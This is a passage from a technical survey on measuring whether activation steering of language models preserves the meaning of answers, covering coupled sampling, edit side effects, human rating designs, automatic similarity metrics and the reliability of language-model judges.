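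Coupling reduces variance much more when the edit changes little. If a single token decides whether an answer explains evaporation, and steering lowers the probability of an explanation from 0.501 to 0.499, coupling reduces the variance of the difference from 0.5 to 0.002. In the example where steering lowers the chance of a warning about two medicines from 99% to 80%, the variance falls only from 0.170 to 0.154. Coupling is therefore most useful for showing that a mild edit does little harm, and a large loss is easier to detect than a small one even without coupling.

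Corvelo Benz and colleagues compared Llama models with about 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions about computer science. Coupled generation needed 40% fewer samples to reach the same error, and up to 75% fewer for sufficiently similar models. Their experiments also included an 8-billion-parameter Llama and copies of it with the parameters stored less precisely, which seems a reasonable comparison for light steering.

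In the earlier formula for the standard error, coupling reduces $V_{\text{within}}$ but does not change $V_{\text{between}}$. If it removed three-quarters of $V_{\text{within}}$, one coupled pair per prompt would be as informative as four independent pairs. With 400 prompts and the values used earlier, the standard error would fall from 0.011 to 0.007.

The savings may be smaller in steering tests, because the multiple-choice answers were only one letter long. On programming problems, where the answers were whole programs, coupling still helped for the most similar pairs of models but not for other pairs. When two models were very different, their scores were almost uncorrelated and coupling made no difference.

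Strong style steering could have the same result even if it preserves all the content. Suppose the steered answer starts with "Good sir" and the unedited one doesn't. The noise is tied to position in the text, so after those words the same noise applies to different parts of the two sentences. Corvelo Benz and colleagues didn't test steered models, but an evaluator could estimate the covariance in a small pilot. Coupled generation takes no more computation than ordinary sampling, so trying it risks little.

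### Coupling and pairwise judgements

Coupling doesn't change average scores, but it can change the results when a judge picks the better of two answers. The paper gives an example with three models and two prompts, where each prompt has one good answer and one bad one. The first two columns show each model's chance of giving the good answer. A model's win rate is how often its answer beats another model's.

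| Model | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Average | Win rate, independent | Win rate, coupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.700 | 0.155 | 0.053 |
| B | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.690 | 0.157 | 0.023 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.695 | 0.162 | 0.030 |

Model A ranks last with independent sampling and first with coupling, even with unlimited samples. The coupled ranking matches the order of the models' average chances of giving the good answer. The two methods disagree because win rates ignore ties, which occur when two models give the same answer, and coupling produces more of them. In this example, counting a tie as half a win would put A first under both methods. The same problem could arise when comparing several steering strengths with a pairwise judge.

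Corvelo Benz and colleagues found a smaller change with real models. They had GPT-4o compare the models' answers to 500 questions from chatbot users. With independent sampling, the 8-billion-parameter Llama and its 8-bit copy tied for first place, with win rates of 0.386 and 0.383. With coupled sampling, the original model alone ranked first, with a win rate of 0.367 against the copy's 0.356.

### Side effects of editing a model's internals

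*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) uses the same sampling noise to compare a model before and after an internal edit, a comparison very close to a steering test. The method also works on existing text for which nobody recorded the noise.

If an unedited answer starts with "Rain", the sum of log probability and noise must have been higher for "Rain" than for any other token. The algorithm draws this sum from the appropriate Gumbel distribution, then draws a lower sum for every other token. Subtracting the log probabilities gives noise values that would have produced "Rain". The algorithm repeats this at each position and runs the edited model with the same noise. A company could use this to find out how a steered model might have answered questions already in its logs, if it still had the original model and its sampling settings.

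Ravfogel and colleagues tested several edits on two older models, GPT2-XL and LLaMA3-8b. They used MEMIT, a method for changing individual facts, to change the Louvre's location to Rome and koalas' habitat to New Zealand. They also steered models towards honesty, steered them on gender, and compared LLaMA3 with its instruction-tuned version. To look for side effects, they took the first five words of 500 Wikipedia sentences and had the original model continue each one for up to 25 tokens. They then generated the edited model's version with the same noise. The sentences were unlikely to be about the subject of the edit, so an ideal edit would have left nearly all the continuations unchanged.

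None of the edits was that precise. MEMIT came closest, with an edit distance of 10–15% between the original and edited versions (edit distance measures how much of one text would have to change to turn it into the other). Both kinds of steering changed more of the text. Ravfogel and colleagues conclude that even steering vectors cause considerable drift in meaning on unrelated text.

The edits also had side effects on text about the edited subject. In 75 sentences that placed the Louvre in Paris, the edited model changed the location to Rome 54.6% of the time, but it often changed other details too. In one sentence, it changed the museum's founding from 1308 under Bernard le Gendre to 1108 under Pope Hadrian.

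This is good evidence that the edits affected text they should not have changed, because with no edit the shared noise would have reproduced every sentence exactly. It is weaker evidence of lost content, because edit distance counts a harmless synonym as a change, and the edited model might mention each fact just as often as before, but in different samples. To test for lost content, an evaluator would need to score the content of many coupled pairs and average the differences. The edits also targeted facts, honesty and gender, so the effect may differ in size for style edits.

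The steered answer in a single pair also depends partly on the choice of sampler, because two samplers with identical probabilities can produce different versions of what the steered model would have said. Ravfogel and colleagues show that a sampler that adds independent noise from one distribution to each token's score must use Gumbel noise, but other kinds of sampler are possible. Average differences over many pairs don't depend on this choice.

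### Choosing a design

| Design | Cost | Access needed | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffling test | Several answers per prompt from each model | The answers and an encoder | Did anything the encoder responds to change? |
| Style-only control | The same, plus rewriting and checking | The same, plus at least one rewriter | Did anything change apart from style? |
| Coupled generation | As little as one pair of answers per prompt | Control of the sampler for both models | How much did the edit change a given score? |

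Encoding the answers is cheap. Rauba and colleagues estimated that 100 million tokens would cost between $2 and $13 at January 2025 prices. Checking the rewrites is probably the most expensive part of any of these designs, especially if people do it.

Coupled generation also requires both models to have the same vocabulary, which steered and unedited models normally do. Someone testing a style prompt on a commercial service usually can't control the sampler, so they would have to use one of the other designs. Coupled answers shouldn't go into the shuffling test, because it assumes all answers are independent.

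Coupling combines well with a style-only control. The evaluator could generate a plain answer and a steered one with the same noise, rewrite the plain one in the target style, and compare the two styled versions. If the steering is mild enough that the answers stay close, this would remove most of the style difference and much of the sampling noise, and a person could then look at the facts that differ.

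## Human ratings and how closely automatic metrics follow them

Researchers judge automatic measures of content preservation against human ratings because a person can ignore "Good sir" and "doth" and notice that an answer no longer mentions evaporation. But the ratings depend on what raters see and what they are asked, and researchers in several recent steering studies asked about something other than meaning.

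### Asking people about meaning

*Mind the Style Gap* (Pauli, Augenstein and Assent, 2025) compared automatic metrics with human ratings of rewritten sentences. An earlier version, *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics* (2025), includes the instructions to raters. Each rater saw the original sentence, the rewrite and the name of the requested style. They gave one score from 1 to 5 for how well the style had changed, and another on the same scale for how well the rewrite preserved any meaning unrelated to that change. Under the instructions, a rewrite could not drop information, invent details or mix up facts unless the requested style made it necessary.

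In one sample, "I just wanna binge-watch Netflix all weekend, fr" became "I would like to binge-watch Hulu throughout the weekend, for real". The rewrite is more formal but names the wrong streaming service, so it should score high on style and low on content.

Tran, Bao and Carpuat (2026), in *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?*, steered models to rewrite Reddit posts as other users might have written them. Raters saw the original post, a rewrite from the steered model and one from an older system called TinyStyler, and chose the rewrite that better preserved the meaning. They could also answer "tie" or "neither".

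In one example from the survey, a football fan argues that a player can be valuable even if the top clubs don't want him, and mentions Robben. One rewrite keeps Robben but breaks off mid-word, while the other is complete but leaves out Robben and the clubs that wouldn't buy him. Raters could reasonably disagree about which rewrite lost more, and their choice doesn't record what was missing. Of the 210 judgements Tran and colleagues collected, 114 favoured the steered model, 71 favoured TinyStyler and 25 were ties. They asked raters about meaning but give no separate result for it.

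*HyperStyler* (2026), another study of imitating authors, reports content ratings separately. The averages for seven systems were close, from 1.07 to 1.20. ParaGuide had the highest content rating and the lowest style score. It may have preserved more meaning because it changed less, or raters may have marked the other systems down for their stronger styles.

Other data also leave it unclear how much style affects content ratings. For Yelp reviews that systems had rewritten to be more positive or negative, Pauli and colleagues found a correlation of −0.34 between people's style and content ratings, so content scores tended to be lower when the sentiment changed more completely. For simplified sentences, the correlation was +0.71, and content ratings were also closely related to fluency. Good systems may do everything well, but raters may also give a sentence a higher content score because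 it is pleasant to read.

Vague instructions make such effects harder to rule out. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* cites a 2021 survey of 97 style-transfer studies, which found that researchers often specified their human evaluations too loosely for others to reproduce them.

### Raters who see only one answer

A rater who sees only the steered answer can't tell what it lost. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues had 23 people score 296 answers for the target concept, fluency and relevance to the instruction. An answer about the sea could leave out evaporation and still get full marks for all three. *From Passive to Persuasive* (2025) includes a content quality rating, but there too raters judged how good each answer was without comparing it to the unedited model's answer.

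*Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) describes a more suitable layout. Three people reviewed each of 320 pairs, seeing the steered and unsteered outputs side by side in random order, without knowing which was which. They judged which output showed more of a given concept, but the same layout would work for a question about meaning.

For a steered chatbot, raters could see the user's question and both answers, and list the facts that are missing, added or different. Some pairs should be two answers from the unedited model, so that the raters' judgments also provide a human version of the self-similarity baseline.

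### How to compute agreement

Krippendorff's alpha compares two kinds of disagreement. For numerical scores, let $D_o$ be the average squared difference between two people's ratings of the same output, and let $D_e$ be the average squared difference between two ratings picked at random from the whole study. Then

$$\text{alpha} = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Alpha depends on the outputs as well as the raters. Suppose ratings of the same output have an average squared difference of 0.5. In a study where half the outputs are good and half bad, $D_e$ might be 2, which gives an alpha of 0.75. If nearly all the outputs are good, $D_e$ might be 0.6, and alpha falls to 0.17 even though the raters are just as careful.

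Pauli and colleagues report an alpha of 0.768 for content on their new test set, compared with 0.32 for meaning in *AuthorMix*. Their clear instructions probably helped, but they had also planted content errors in half of the rewrites, which makes the ratings more spread out. The same caution applies to *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026), in which two people's scores for 180 answers had a correlation of 0.93. The raters had a detailed scoring guide and marked the passage that supported each score. But a third of the answers came from models steered towards a behaviour and a third from models steered away from it, so large differences were easy to find. (The scores were for behaviour, not meaning.)

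Averaging several people's ratings reduces the noise. If one person's ratings have reliability $R_1$, the average of $k$ people's ratings has reliability

$$R_k = \frac{k R_1}{1 + (k-1) R_1}$$

If we treat the *AuthorMix* alpha of 0.32 as a rough estimate of one rater's reliability ($R_1$), the average of three raters has a reliability of 0.59, and it takes nine raters to reach 0.8. Noise in the ratings also limits how well any metric can score, because its correlation with the average of $k$ ratings can't normally exceed $\sqrt{R_k}$. With three such raters, even a perfect metric would have a correlation of only about 0.76.

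### What people rated in the style-vector study

Diallo and colleagues ran the largest human study of style steering discussed here, in which they steered a version of Llama-3 towards six emotions. They recruited 227 people and excluded 37 who failed a test of recognising emotions in text or finished suspiciously fast. The other 190 provided more than 7,000 ratings.

Each person read 48 texts written in response to one of 19 prompts, such as a request to comment on a customer's review of a business. The texts covered every combination of six target emotions and eight steering strengths, including zero. Ten people rated the texts for each prompt, scoring every text from 0 to 7 on each emotion and on comprehensibility.

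The table gives the average rating of the target emotion without steering and at the highest strength, 0.35. It also gives the reliability of the emotion ratings, measured by the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variance in ratings due to real differences between texts.

| Target emotion | No steering | Strength 0.35 | Reliability, one rater | Reliability, average of ten |
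|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.91 | 3.10 | 0.33 | 0.79 |
| Disgust | 0.75 | 4.86 | 0.43 | 0.87 |
| Fear | 0.85 | 4.80 | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| Joy | 2.57 | 3.83 | 0.42 | 0.85 |
| Sadness | 1.35 | 3.54 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| Surprise | 1.47 | 1.18 | 0.05 | 0.28 |

Steering worked for every emotion except surprise. Individual raters often disagreed, but averages across ten raters were fairly reliable for the other five emotions. Comprehensibility held up until a steering strength of about 0.15 and then fell, most steeply for disgust and surprise.

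Diallo and colleagues also compared human ratings with an automatic emotion classifier's scores. Their abstract describes the average correlation of 0.776 as agreement about quality, but they calculated it from ratings of emotional intensity. Each emotion's correlation uses only eight pairs of averages, one for each steering strength. Two scores that both rise with steering strength will have a high correlation, even if they disagree about individual texts. People also rated texts steered towards anger higher for disgust and sadness, while the classifier's scores for emotions other than the target generally stayed flat or fell.

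None of these ratings measure retained meaning. The raters had read the unsteered text for the same prompt, so the study could have included a question about meaning. The comprehensibility ratings are also hard to interpret, because the instructions for them were a single sentence that didn't define comprehensibility. Diallo and colleagues acknowledge that some raters may have judged grammar and fluency while others gave lower ratings to texts with difficult ideas.

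### Two sentences and five kinds of metric

Human ratings are too slow and expensive for every steering strength and prompt, so evaluators usually rely on automatic metrics. These invented sentences show what each kind can miss:

- Original: "Rivers carry salt to the sea."
- Changed fact: "Winds carry salt to the sea."
- Changed style: "Good sir, the rivers bear their salt unto the deep."

A good measure of content preservation should score the Shakespearean sentence above the one about winds.

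**Word overlap.** BLEU, originally a metric for machine translation, calculates how many of the output's sequences of one, two, three and four words also appear in the comparison text, and takes the geometric mean of the four shares. (It also lowers the score of outputs that are too short.) For the sentence about winds, the shares are 5/6, 4/5, 3/4 and 2/3, so the score is

$$\left(\tfrac{5}{6} \cdot \tfrac{4}{5} \cdot \tfrac{3}{4} \cdot \tfrac{2}{3}\right)^{1/4} = \left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^{1/4} \approx 0.76$$

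The Shakespearean sentence shares no two consecutive words with the original, so it scores zero. METEOR also matches word stems and synonyms, so it could pair "bear" with "carry", but it would still score the sentence about winds much higher.

BERTScore represents each token in context as an embedding, matches it to the most similar token in the other text, and averages the similarities. Five of the six words in the sentence about winds have a nearly perfect match, and "winds" may not be far from "rivers" because both are natural forces that carry things. "Good sir" has nothing to match. Cosine similarity between whole-sentence embeddings has a similar problem, since one wrong noun may change the embedding less than a change of register does. BLEURT is a neural network trained to predict human ratings of sentence pairs. This training could make it sensitive to some small changes that matter,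 but its input doesn't include the style the user requested.

QuestEval generates questions from the texts, answers them using each text, and compares the answers. The question "What carries salt to the sea?" would expose the change from rivers to winds. The Shakespearean sentence could score lower if QuestEval treats "the deep" and "the sea" as different answers. QuestEval will also fail to detect an error that no question covers.

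Two-way entailment uses a model trained to recognise logical implication to check whether the original and the output imply each other. If the output omits something, it no longer implies the original, and if it includes an invented detail, the original no longer implies it. The sentence about winds fails in both directions. The Shakespearean one should pass if the model interprets "unto the deep" correctly and doesn't treat "Good sir" as a new claim. This test is often too strict for a chatbot's answers. For example, the unedited model's two answers about the sea fail in both directions because one mentions evaporation and the other mentions vents.

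**Style-conditional metrics** don't count the requested style change as lost content. The simplest way to do this is to remove style words before comparing the texts. Another is to tell a language model which style the user requested and ask it to score the rest of the meaning.

Zhenxin Fu and colleagues (2018) replaced word counts with the cosine similarity of pooled word vectors. Mir and colleagues (2019) pointed out that BLEU between an output and its source does not separate style changes from content changes, so they masked sentiment words. Lai and colleagues (2022) collected human ratings of formal and informal rewrites to test which metrics agreed with them. *A Call for Standardization and Validation of Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (2023) found that practice was still inconsistent and that researchers had validated only a few of the automatic metrics.

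### A test set with planted errors

Pauli and colleagues suspected that the existing human ratings were a poor test of metrics. In earlier studies, similarity metrics matched human ratings reasonably well, even though they cannot separate style from content. Language models that were given the requested style did no better, though they seemed more suitable for the task.

To test this, they built 500 new samples in which style and content pull a similarity score in opposite directions. Each original sentence has two rewrites:

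- One changes the style a lot and keeps the content.
- The other changes the style less, stays closer to the original wording and contains a content error.

The errors replace, omit or add a piece of information. GPT-4o-mini generated 400 of the samples, which rewrite headlines to be catchier, emails to be more polite, requests to be more persuasive and informal sentences to be more formal. The researchers wrote the other 100 by hand. Half of these make news headlines more positive, and the rest remove toxic language.

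Three people rated each sample for style and content. The average style score was 4.27 out of 5, so most of the style changes worked.

Some of the samples are debatable. A headline about the Chinese president having lunch with the Brazilian president became one in which they "strengthen important ties over lunch". This rewrite was supposed to keep the content, but the original doesn't mention ties. In the paired rewrite, the Chinese president has lunch with "the Brazilian first lady", which is clearly a worse error. The high agreement between raters suggests that most contrasts were easy to judge.

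Pauli and colleagues tested nine metrics on this set and on six older collections. They used Spearman correlation, which measures how closely a metric's ranking of the samples matches the ranking from human ratings. It is 1 when the two rankings match, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The table gives the results for metrics that compare an output with its source. The first two columns are averages over the older collections. The judges are Llama 3 models of three sizes, prompted to score meaning from 1 to 5. LogProb is a new metric designed by Pauli and colleagues.

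| Metric | Older data, outputs from systems | Older data, human rewrites | New test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.58 | 0.33 | −0.13 |
| METEOR | 0.57 | 0.35 | −0.05 |
| BERTScore | 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| BLEURT | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| QuestEval | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Judge, 70B | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Judge, 8B | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Judge, 3B | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.31 |
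| LogProb, 8B | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| LogProb, 3B | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| LogProb, 1B | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.37 |

On the older system outputs, BERTScore and BLEURT followed human ratings more closely than the largest judge did. On the new set, the judge had a correlation of 0.78 with them, while cosine similarity had none. The ninth metric, COMET, needs a human-written reference for every sentence and had no significant correlation with human ratings on either of the hand-written tasks.

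Embedding scores agreed least with human ratings when the style change affected sentiment. The correlation for cosine similarity was −0.50 on the headlines that became more positive and −0.30 on the sentences that became less toxic. It was slightly positive for politeness and formality, but not statistically significant. BERTScore reached 0.35 on politeness. An embedding score may therefore be more misleading for a model steered towards joy than for one steered towards formal English.

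Newer encoders might do better. Pauli and colleagues computed cosine similarity with the LaBSE encoder, while the DRESS similarity scores come from BGE. Anyone who wants to use a different encoder could first test it on these 500 samples.

### Why the older data flattered similarity metrics

Pauli and colleagues attribute the earlier results to the kinds of output in the older collections. Systems often copied much of the source word for word, and people rated the content of these near-copies highly. The human-written rewrites had little or no seriously damaged content, so they couldn't be used to test whether a metric could detect such damage.

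A simple model shows why the choice of outputs matters so much. Suppose a perfect copy has a similarity of 1, a large style change lowers it by $s$, and a content error lowers it by $e$. If all the outputs have the same small style change, it lowers every score by about the same amount, and the outputs without content errors still score highest.

In the new test set, one rewrite changes the style and scores about $1 - s$, and the other contains an error and scores about $1 - e$, where $s$ and $e$ are the resulting drops in score. The metric ranks them correctly only if $s$ is smaller than $e$. A large style change lowers BLEU much more than one wrong word does, so BLEU tends to be higher for the rewrite with the error. Where $s$ and $e$ are about equal, the correlation with human ratings is close to zero.

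The new set is deliberately difficult, so its results can't be used to estimate how often similarity will mislead an evaluator of ordinary steered answers. In practice, stronger steering often increases style and damages content at the same time. Similarity and human content ratings would then fall together and appear to agree well, even if most of the fall in similarity came from style. The risk of being misled is greatest when comparing two methods with different style strengths, because the method with the weaker style has an advantage in similarity scores.

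The judge may have been about as accurate on some of the older data as on the new set, even though its correlation was higher on the new set. Planted errors make content ratings more spread out and easier to agree on, which raises the highest correlation any metric could achieve. That effect can't explain the drop in the similarity metrics' correlations, because they had the same advantage.

### Scoring with token probabilities

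The LogProb metric uses a language model without asking it for a score. The software gives the model the original sentence $X$ with one of three instructions: rewrite it in the requested style, paraphrase it, or repeat it. It then reads off the probability of each token in the finished output, given the instruction and the tokens before it. Each token keeps the highest of its three probabilities, and the content score is the average logarithm:

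$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \max\left(p_i^{\text{style}},\; p_i^{\text{paraphrase}},\; p_i^{\text{repeat}}\right)$$

A token copied from the original is probable when the model is instructed to repeat the text. "Unto" is improbable in a repetition but fairly probable in a Shakespearean rewrite, so its penalty is small. "Winds" should be improbable under all three instructions.

Here is a rough calculation that counts words as tokens and uses invented probabilities. If "Winds" has a probability of 0.001 and the other five words have 0.9 each, the sentence scores

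$$\frac{\ln 0.001 + 5 \ln 0.9}{6} \approx -1.24$$

If each of the ten words in the Shakespearean sentence has a probability of 0.5, the sentence scores −0.69 and correctly ranks first. If each has a probability of 0.3, it scores −1.20, almost the same as the sentence with the error. A free rewrite involves many wording choices, and each lowers the score a little even if it doesn't change the meaning.

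LogProb did clearly better than a judge using the same 3-billion-parameter model, with a correlation of 0.54 against 0.31 on the new set. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the judge did slightly better, at 0.67 against 0.63. LogProb is faster because the model doesn't have to generate any text. With the 8-billion-parameter model, it took 0.07 seconds per sample, compared with 0.37 for the judge. LogProb also works with a 1-billion-parameter model, whereas a judge of that size failed to give its score in the right format more than half the time.

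The formula has two weaknesses for chatbot answers. It averages over tokens, so a word with a probability of 0.001 lowers the score of a 200-token answer by only about 0.03. It also scores only the tokens that are present, so an answer that stops before it reaches evaporation could still score well. An evaluator could reduce the first problem by scoring each sentence separately, and the second by also scoring the original given the output, but Pauli and colleagues tested neither.

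### Steered text and longer answers

Most of this evidence concerns single sentences, and Pauli and colleagues didn't test two-way entailment. Tran and colleagues provide newer results on both points, but without human ratings of meaning to check them against. They compared each rewrite with the original post using embedding similarity (from the SBERT encoder) and a two-way entailment score. The table gives their results for a small Llama model on Reddit posts at several steering strengths. Higher style scores mean a closer match to the target author.

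| Steering strength | Style | Embedding similarity | Two-way entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.20 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| 0.1 | −0.22 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| 0.3 | 0.17 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

Between steering strengths of 0.1 and 0.3, the style became stronger without any loss of embedding similarity, so not every change of style lowers this encoder's similarity scores. Between 0.5 and 0.9, embedding similarity fell from 0.76 to 0.30. The style score and one of the other two style measures also fell, while the third kept rising. The encoder's sensitivity to style therefore probably doesn't explain most of the drop in similarity, and the entailment scores also indicate that the rewrites lost meaning.

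Oddly, increasing steering strength slightly from zero raised entailment from 0.72 to 0.91 with almost no change in style, and Tran and colleagues don't explain why. Here too, part of the gap between the entailment score and 1 exists without any steering.

The printed examples show losses of meaning that the averages can hide. One post says that Rooney isn't for sale because Mourinho, his manager, still sees an important role for him. The steered version clearly omits that reason. It says only that the other person is wrong to think Rooney is on the market, and it begins and ends with "lol".

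On longer texts, the two metrics give very different pictures. Tran and colleagues tested 100 long posts as well as the short ones. The table gives the results for their method with a small Qwen model and for TinyStyler:

| Texts | System | Length compared with original | Embedding similarity | Two-way entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short Reddit posts | Steered Qwen | 1.26 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Short Reddit posts | TinyStyler | 4.40 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
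| Long posts | Steered Qwen | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| Long posts | TinyStyler | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.25 |

TinyStyler's versions of the long posts were only about a third as long as the originals, so they must have left out a lot. Embedding similarity was still 0.70, close to the 0.74 for short posts, but entailment fell from 0.64 to 0.25. This is good evidence that embedding similarity can miss large omissions from long texts, perhaps because a shortened text still has the same topic. Some encoders also ignore everything after the first few hundred tokens.

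The steered model's entailment score of 0.52 is harder to interpret, because the rewrites may have changed many details or the entailment model may not work well on long texts. Human ratings could settle this, but Tran and colleagues chose the 70 shortest items for their human study to save raters' time. GPT-4.1 compared the long rewrites, but only for style.

*Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (2026) covers another kind of longer text, abstracts of scientific papers in the style of particular authors. It uses a language model to check whether each abstract describes the intended paper. This check would catch an abstract on the wrong topic but could easily miss one that reversed the paper's main result.

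The same study shows that content can affect style scores too. A classifier meant to identify the author from style was right at most 53.2% of the time, and it was still right 31.0% of the time when a model wrote the abstracts in a neutral style from the same outlines. A steered model that keeps to an author's usual subjects could therefore score higher on style without matching the author's style more closely.

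For long answers, it would probably be better to have people compare the texts claim by claim than to give each one an overall score. The Rooney post claims that he isn't for sale and that his manager still wants him, and the steered version keeps only the first claim. With lists of claims for even a few dozen long answers, an evaluator could check whether an automatic metric detects this kind of omission.

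## Language models as judges of retained meaning

A language model can compare hundreds of long answers in the time a person needs to compare a few. On Pauli and colleagues' new test set, the largest model used as a judge agreed with human ratings far better than similarity metrics did. Whether an evaluator can trust such a judge depends on which texts it receives, what the prompt asks, and whether its errors change with the style of the answer.

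### Four ways to question a judge

With the simplest prompt, like the GPT-4 prompt in the DRESS study, the judge scores the steered answer alone, so the score can't reflect what steering removed. A better prompt also includes the unedited answer, and the judge rates how much of its meaning the steered answer keeps, apart from the requested change in style. This measures content preservation, but a score of 3 out of 5 doesn't show what is missing.

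In a forced choice, the judge receives the unedited answer and two steered ones, perhaps from different methods, and picks the steered answer that keeps more of the meaning. This helps rank methods, but the chosen answer may still have lost half the content.

A claim-by-claim check takes more work, but a person can verify the result. Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot about returning some headphones. Here are two invented answers:

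- Unedited: "You can return the headphones within 30 days. You'll need the receipt. We refund the full price, but you pay for postage."
- Steered: "Good sir, send back thy headphones ere thirty days be past. We shall restore thy every penny and pay the carrier too. Pray keep the box unopened."

The judge first lists the claims in the unedited answer and looks for each one in the steered answer:

| Claim in the unedited answer | In the steered answer |
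|---|---|
| The customer can return the headphones within 30 days | Kept |
| The customer needs the receipt | Lost |
| The shop refunds the full price | Kept |
| The customer pays for postage | Contradicted |

It then repeats the check in the other direction:

| Claim in the steered answer | In the unedited answer |
|---|---|
| The customer can return the headphones within 30 days | Present |
| The shop refunds the full price | Present |
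| The shop pays for postage | Contradicted |
| The box must stay unopened | Absent, so added |

The steered answer keeps two of the four claims. The reverse check also finds the new condition about the box, which the first check would miss. The contradiction about postage appears in both tables, so the evaluator should count it only once.

The share of claims kept depends on how the judge divides the text. If the judge treated the right to return the headphones and the 30-day limit as separate claims, the steered answer would keep three of five claims. Comparisons between steering methods should therefore use the same list of claims for each unedited answer. The share also gives every claim equal weight, although a customer might care far more about postage than about the receipt.

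### What the AxBench judge scores

A common judging protocol in steering research comes from *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that tests whether a method can make a model bring a given concept into its answers. The concept might be the Golden Gate Bridge. A judge, GPT-4o-mini, gives each steered answer three separate scores of 0, 1 or 2:

- The concept score measures how well the answer incorporates the concept.
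- The instruct score measures how closely the answer relates to the user's instruction.
- The fluency score measures how fluent the answer is.

The overall score is their harmonic mean:

$$\frac{3}{\frac{1}{\text{concept}} + \frac{1}{\text{instruct}} + \frac{1}{\text{fluency}}}$$

If any score is 0, the overall score is 0. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, slightly below their ordinary average of 1.67.

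None of the three scores measures whether the steered answer keeps the unedited answer's content, and the judge never receives the unedited answer. The instruct score comes closest, but its prompt limits the judge to considering the topic, "regardless of grammar, coherence, or informativeness". For example, if the concept is Shakespearean English, the steered model could get full marks on all three scores by answering the question about the sea with "Good sir, the sea is salt because the whales do weep therein."

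AxBench tests concept steering, where adding content is often the aim, so a high AxBench score isn't evidence that a style edit preserved meaning. A low instruct score is more informative, because an answer that has left the topic has probably lost its content too. Wu and colleagues found that stronger steering lowered the instruct score for every method whose strength they varied.

They also give a good reason to score each quality separately. When they tried a single prompt for all the qualities, the judge usually overlooked a missing concept if the answer followed the instruction. A judge scoring style and content together might likewise overlook a missing fact in a convincing imitation of Shakespeare.

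Researchers still use AxBench. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests a new kind of steering vector on it and defines success as expressing the concept while fulfilling the instruction. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) uses AxBench ratings to argue that sparse autoencoders, networks that find steering directions without labelled examples, can outperform simple baselines. Its code repository includes all the generated answers. If these include unsteered answers to the same instructions, researchers could have a judge compare the content of the steered and unsteered answers.

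### How often a judge contradicts itself

AxBench's judge runs at temperature 1, so it can give the same answer different scores. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measured how often this changes a verdict. For each of 29 questions, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each compared two good answers 50 times. On average, 13.3% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts and 13.9% of GPT-4.1-mini's differed from the judge's own majority verdict on the same question. Verdicts on most questions were fairly stable, with median rates of 4% and 6%, but about a quarter of the questions had rates above 20%.

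At temperature zero, the averages fell to 2.8% and 7.9%. Yagubyan attributes the remaining changes to the server. However, the main experiment also shuffled the order of the two answers between runs. If the temperature-zero test did the same, the order could have caused some of the remaining changes.

Deciding whether a summary is factually consistent with its source article is closer to judging retained meaning. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) gave this task to three open-weight judges and ran each one three times with identical settings. The table gives each judge's agreement with itself (Krippendorff's alpha) and its accuracy against human labels. Accuracy is the average of the percentages of consistent and inconsistent summaries that the judge labeled correctly, so guessing would score 50%.

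| Judge | Agreement with itself | Accuracy, one run | Majority of three runs | Sampling off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled version | 0.63 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

A majority vote raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points. Haldar and Hockenmaier also conclude that turning sampling off lowers accuracy, but the losses of 0.2 to 0.7 points were no larger than the standard deviation across single runs. The task resembles only the reverse half of a claim check, because a good summary should leave things out.

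Newer judges are more consistent. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 judgements from 21 models at temperature zero. For the 16 models they ran repeatedly, average reliability across runs was 0.943 on MT-Bench, where the task is to pick which of two chatbot answers people preferred, and 0.911 on JudgeBench, where the task is to pick the objectively better answer. Judging retained meaning is probably more like JudgeBench, since it has little to do with taste.

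Repeating a judgement reduces random error but not consistent error. In Yagubyan's data, a single run matched the judge's 50-run majority verdict 86.6% of the time, and reaching 95% agreement took 11 runs. However, the majority verdict may itself be wrong. If a judge recognises a particular preserved answer in only 40% of runs, a majority vote over 11 runs will recognise it only about 25% of the time.

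*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a pre-registered audit of essay scoring, separates random variation in a judge's scores from its average severity. For the 11 judges also tested at temperature zero, sampling caused between 38% and 100% of the variation across repeated scores at temperature 0.7. Changing the temperature moved each judge's average severity by at most 9 points in 1,000. Running a harsh judge more times therefore does not make its scores less harsh on average.

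The wording of the prompt can also affect the verdict. Yagubyan gave the judges two prompts with the same meaning, and the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. Messing found that prompt wording hardly affected an average safety score. The two results are compatible, because changes to individual close verdicts can largely cancel out in an average.

### Answer order

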